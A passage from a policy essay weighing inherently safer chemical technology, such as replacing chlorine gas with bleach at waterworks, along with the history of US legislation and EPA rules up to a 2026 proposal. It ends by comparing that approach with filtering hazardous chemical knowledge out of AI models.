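### The case for removing the hazard

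Guards, background checks and AI safeguards all depend on identifying the few people who mean harm. A smaller stock of toxic chemicals limits the damage any of these people can do, including an employee with every password or a hacker who has reached the plant's controls. It also limits the damage from accidents, such as a leak from a corroded valve. Accidents are far more common than attacks, so a plant may recover the cost of reducing its stock even if nobody ever attacks it.

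All this assumes that removing a hazard in one place does not recreate it somewhere else. At the 2006 hearing, Hendershot, an engineer who had helped write a leading book on inherently safer design, warned that a change that looks safer locally can increase hazards elsewhere. He gave the example of CFC refrigerants, which were less toxic and flammable than the ones they replaced. Scientists later found that CFCs damaged the environment, and many have since been phased out.

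Switching to bleach shifts some of the danger to the bleach manufacturer. In Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine*, David Cynamon pointed out that a traditional bleach factory still has to buy chlorine. "The risk is just being passed along," he said. He was right about the supply chain, although he chaired a company that planned to make chlorine on site from salt and water and stood to gain from stricter rules.

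Whether the total risk falls depends on where the chlorine ends up. Let *p* be the annual probability of a major release at a site and *N* the number of people within its reach. Adding up the sites gives the expected number of people within reach of a release each year:

E = p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + … + pₙNₙ

Suppose that ten waterworks use chlorine gas, each with 50,000 people within reach of a major release and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year. The expected number of people exposed is 10 × 50,000 / 10,000 = 50 a year. All ten then switch to bleach from a new factory that receives chlorine by rail and has 100,000 people within reach. Its annual chance of a release is 1 in 2,000 because it handles much more gas. The expected number exposed is then 100,000 / 2,000 = 50, the same as before. If only 10,000 people lived near the factory, it would be five. These numbers are invented and leave out the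 risk from the railway, but they show that the objection that switching only moves the risk can be decisive for one project and weak for another.

A bleach factory can avoid much of this problem by making its own chlorine as needed. But Tim Maegly, who owned such a business, told Scientific American that a plant using salt could cost about $30 million, compared with $2 million or less for one that bought chlorine gas. Bleach is also only about 14% chlorine, so a waterworks needs roughly seven times the weight it would need of chlorine gas, and more deliveries. Workers who mishandle bleach can still cause a toxic release. At a Kansas factory in 2016, a delivery of another chemical went into a tank of bleach by mistake, and more than 140 people sought medical attention.

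Minimising a stock can similarly shift risk to transport, because a plant that halves its storage without using less chlorine needs twice as many deliveries. Barack Obama, then a senator for Illinois, replied at the hearing that critics relied on theoretical examples of this, while hundreds of real facilities had stopped using dangerous chemicals. He thought the possibility of shifting risk was a reason for the government to get involved, since a single facility might overlook the effects elsewhere. This is a good answer if the regulator looks at the whole supply chain, but Cynamon complained that the bill then before Congress did not provide for this.

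The railways wanted substitution more than most. US law obliges them to carry chlorine for any customer who makes a reasonable request, and they argued that these shipments brought in little revenue while one bad accident could bankrupt a company. In 2008 their trade association called on chemical companies to stop making dangerous chemicals that had safer substitutes on the market. The railways had an interest in shedding this liability, but their support for substitution makes it hard to argue that it burdens them unfairly.

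Cities had a similar complaint. At the hearing, P.J. Crowley of the Center for American Progress said that places that had stopped using chlorine gas were still at risk because trains carried it through them to places that still used it. A city that pays to switch can therefore fully protect its residents only if others switch too.

### When there is no substitute

Some of the chemistry can't be changed without changing the product. PVC contains chlorine, and nearly all polyurethane depends on phosgene. Hendershot argued that companies can manage such hazards well, and compared them with air travel, which is not inherently safe but has an excellent record because of the effort that goes into it. The comparison is a sound argument against insisting on inherent safety everywhere, but a weaker one against regulation, because airlines are among the most heavily regulated companies.

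Supporters of a legal requirement had not proposed banning these processes. Senator James Jeffords of Vermont told the hearing that a bill the committee approved unanimously in 2002, while he was chairman, would have required safer technology only where it was practicable. The lack of substitutes therefore limits how much danger such a law could remove, but it is not a reason to avoid replacing chlorine gas at a waterworks.

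Cost and reliability matter even where a substitute exists. Jim Palmer, the president of a bleach company, was planning a large new salt-based plant but wanted to run it for a while before building others. He asked Scientific American how safe a community would be if the plant broke down and left people without clean drinking water. A waterworks can reduce that risk by keeping a reserve of bleach or a second supplier, though both cost money.

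### Who should decide

Industry's main argument against a mandate is that operators understand their plants better than regulators do. David Moore, a consultant who had carried out inherently safer technology studies in California and New Jersey, told the senators that the concept was vague and that assessing it required a great deal of judgement. A paper from Texas A&M University, which the committee's chairman, James Inhofe, entered into the record, stated that there was no systematic method for measuring inherent safety. Hendershot agreed, and added that engineers and money used to replace old technology would not be available for inventing new products.

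Although operators surely know more about their own processes, a company that knows how to reduce a danger may still decline to pay for it, since much of the benefit goes to its neighbours. Inhofe thought the survey undermined this point, because 284 facilities had switched without any federal order. But the survey looked at facilities that had left the Risk Management Program. They could escape its federal duties by giving up the chemical, so regulation may well have helped persuade them. The later security standards gave companies a similar incentive, and DHS reported that more than 3,000 facilities had eliminated, reduced or changed their holdings of regulated chemicals.

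New Jersey took a middle course by ordering 157 facilities to evaluate inherently safer technology without requiring them to adopt it. Lisa Jackson, the state's environment commissioner, told the hearing that officials had visited about 100 of the facilities and found excellent compliance. This is evidence that companies can carry out such evaluations, but it does not show that the plants became safer.

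Both sides at the hearing also claimed support from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Obama quoted a recent Academies study as calling inherently safer technology "the most desirable solution" for preventing releases caused by terrorists. Inhofe asked Hendershot, who had served on the study's committee, whether it had recommended a federal mandate. Hendershot said it had not, because its task was to advise DHS on research. The two statements are compatible, since a committee can prefer an approach without recommending that the law require it.

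A 2012 study by the Academies examined a West Virginia pesticide plant that kept storing methyl isocyanate for decades after Bhopal. It found that the best opportunity to adopt inherently safer technology comes early in process design. This supports industry's view that changing an existing plant is harder, but it also means a company can be left with a dangerous design for decades if nobody questions it at the start.

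### From the 2006 vote to the 2026 proposal

A week before the 2006 hearing, another Senate committee had voted 11 to 5 against adding a requirement for inherently safer technology to a chemical security bill. Inhofe welcomed the result, calling the concept an environmental idea that activists had repackaged as security after the September 11 attacks. Biden replied that environmental rules dealt with plants running as intended, while inherently safer technology dealt with what happened if someone attacked one. The idea's origins have little bearing on whether it works. The security rules that Congress authorised later that year did not include the requirement.

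The House of Representatives went further in November 2009, when it passed the Chemical and Water Security Act by 230 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on the bill. According to the Center for American Progress, it would have required high-hazard plants to review ways to reduce the consequences of an attack. The most hazardous plants would have had to adopt those that were feasible, cost-effective and likely to reduce the overall risk. The bill also offered limited funding.

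The EPA then took up the idea to prevent accidents. In 2017 it required paper mills, refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies, but it withdrew the requirement in 2019. The 2024 rule restored it for refineries and chemical manufacturers in the strictest tier of the Risk Management Program. Three groups of these plants also had to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable: refineries that used hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, to make petrol; plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant; and plants that had recently had a serious accident.

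Those facilities also had to adopt at least one safety measure after each analysis, but it didn't have to be inherently safer. It could be a passive measure, such as a blast wall, or a combination of alarms and procedures that gave as much protection. The rule did not require waterworks to do the analysis, since they are utilities, so the facilities with the cheapest and best-tested substitute for chlorine gas did not have to consider it.

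The February 2026 proposal would remove all these duties for existing plants. E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs* reports that about 1,500 plants would no longer need the analysis. Instead, companies in any industry would have to analyse safer options when designing a new process in the program's strictest tier. This could include some new chlorine systems at waterworks. The EPA would also collect data on which safer designs companies considered and why they rejected them, which would help fill a large gap in the evidence.

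Cost is a much better argument for this part of the proposal than for the limits on public information. The safer-technology changes account for about 86% of the savings the EPA expects from the whole proposal. The EPA estimates that analysing and adopting safer measures would cost the 662 most affected facilities $208.9 million a year, or about $316,000 each. Accidents at those facilities cost an average of $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would have to cut accident costs by about 75% to pay for themselves, and the EPA knows of no evidence that they would.

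That calculation leaves out a disaster worse than any in those ten years, although preventing one is a main purpose of inherently safer design. Let *f* be the share of ordinary accident costs that the measures prevent, *q* the reduction in the annual probability of a disaster, and *L* its cost in millions of dollars. The measures pay for themselves when:

f × 277.6 + q × L > 208.9

If they prevented 20% of ordinary accident costs and a disaster would cost $20 billion, *q* would have to be at least 0.77%, or about 1 in 130 a year across all the facilities. That is a large reduction for a type of disaster the United States has not had, so the EPA's doubts about the cost are reasonable. But it should not have treated this benefit as zero. The EPA also acknowledges that its accident costs omit some kinds of harm.

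The EPA's use of accident records is less convincing. The agency points out that most accidents with effects beyond the plant happened at facilities outside this group, but the 662 facilities in the group had 27% of such accidents (91 of 335) while making up about 6% of facilities in the program. On average, each had about six times as many as a facility outside the group. Part of the difference arises because the 2024 rule selected some of the 662 for having had an accident.

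The EPA also notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, which it takes as a sign that existing prevention programs work. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that these figures predate the main duties in the 2024 rule. That timing is consistent with the EPA's view, since accidents fell without those duties, but it also means the figures can't show whether the duties would have reduced accidents further.

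New Jersey's experience is also inconclusive. In 2019 the EPA relied partly on a comparison showing that accident rates were no lower in places with similar rules than in the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey had too few relevant accidents, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion.

The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, opposes the proposal, calling it "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA’s proposed chemical safety revisions would ‘hinder’ good practices, safety board says* (2026). State officials argue, in comments published by the California Attorney General, that most of the danger comes from ageing plants. A rule for new processes would not apply to those plants until they added a new process. The EPA would instead use inspections and enforcement to require changes at plants with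 poor records. This would spare well-run plants some expense, but an inspector might not arrive until after a serious accident.

Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that lawsuits over the earlier rules are mostly pending but dormant, and the law firm expects the next rule to be challenged in court too. Because the proposal isn't final, a company deciding whether to redesign a plant can't be sure which duties will apply when the work is finished.

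### Compared with removing knowledge from a model

The table compares inherently safer technology with knowledge removal for toxic industrial chemicals. The entries on knowledge removal are partly judgements.

| | Inherently safer technology | Knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often under $1 million for a waterworks, but up to hundreds of millions for a refinery | Low computing cost, plus the value of any help that users lose |
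| Who bears it | Plant owners and their customers, sometimes taxpayers | AI developers, workers and emergency responders |
| Insiders | Limits the harm they can do | Almost no effect |
| Accidents | Can prevent them or make them smaller | No benefit, and possibly worse advice |
| Small-scale misuse | Reduces theft from plants, but does little about household products | May withhold some instructions |

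Removing knowledge from a model is much cheaper than switching plants to safer technology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. If training a model cost $1 billion, a filter at 1% would cost $10 million, about a twentieth of what the EPA's safer-technology requirements would cost the most affected plants each year. Replacing one refinery's hydrogen fluoride process can cost as much as $900 million. But the filter protects people only against attackers who would have used that model and could not find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

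The two approaches also differ in who bears the burden. A town that converts its waterworks pays to protect its own residents. When a developer removes too much knowledge from a model, it pays for the computing, but a nurse or fire crew may get a worse answer. These users have no say in the decision and may never learn that a filter caused the problem.

The case for changing the plant is clearest with insiders, because they already have what they need to cause a leak. A smaller tank limits the harm they can do. It also limits the harm from careless staff, whom a safeguard that looks for harmful intent would miss.

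Inherently safer technology does less to prevent small-scale misuse. Keeping fewer chlorine cylinders at waterworks would leave fewer to steal, and the Tamil Tigers and Iraqi insurgents both got their chlorine from industry. But someone planning to misuse household products needs nothing from a chemical plant. Manufacturers could reformulate some of those products, and shops could restrict sales of others, as happened in Japan in 2008. An AI model that withholds the procedure may also help.

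Safer plant design would also not stop an attacker who tried to make phosgene or hydrogen cyanide. Withholding knowledge would help more here, though refusals and classifiers can do that while leaving the chemistry available to industry. Safer design is also slow and local. An American waterworks that switches to bleach protects its neighbours but not people near a plant in another country, while a developer's decision about a model affects users almost everywhere.

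A plant owner can adopt safer technology while an AI developer removes hazardous knowledge from a model, but removing too much could make safer design harder. An engineer comparing chlorine gas with bleach has to know how each behaves in a leak, and a chemist looking for a way to avoid phosgene has to understand what it does in the existing process. A model could help both find a less dangerous method, but only if it retains knowledge of the chemistry they want to replace.
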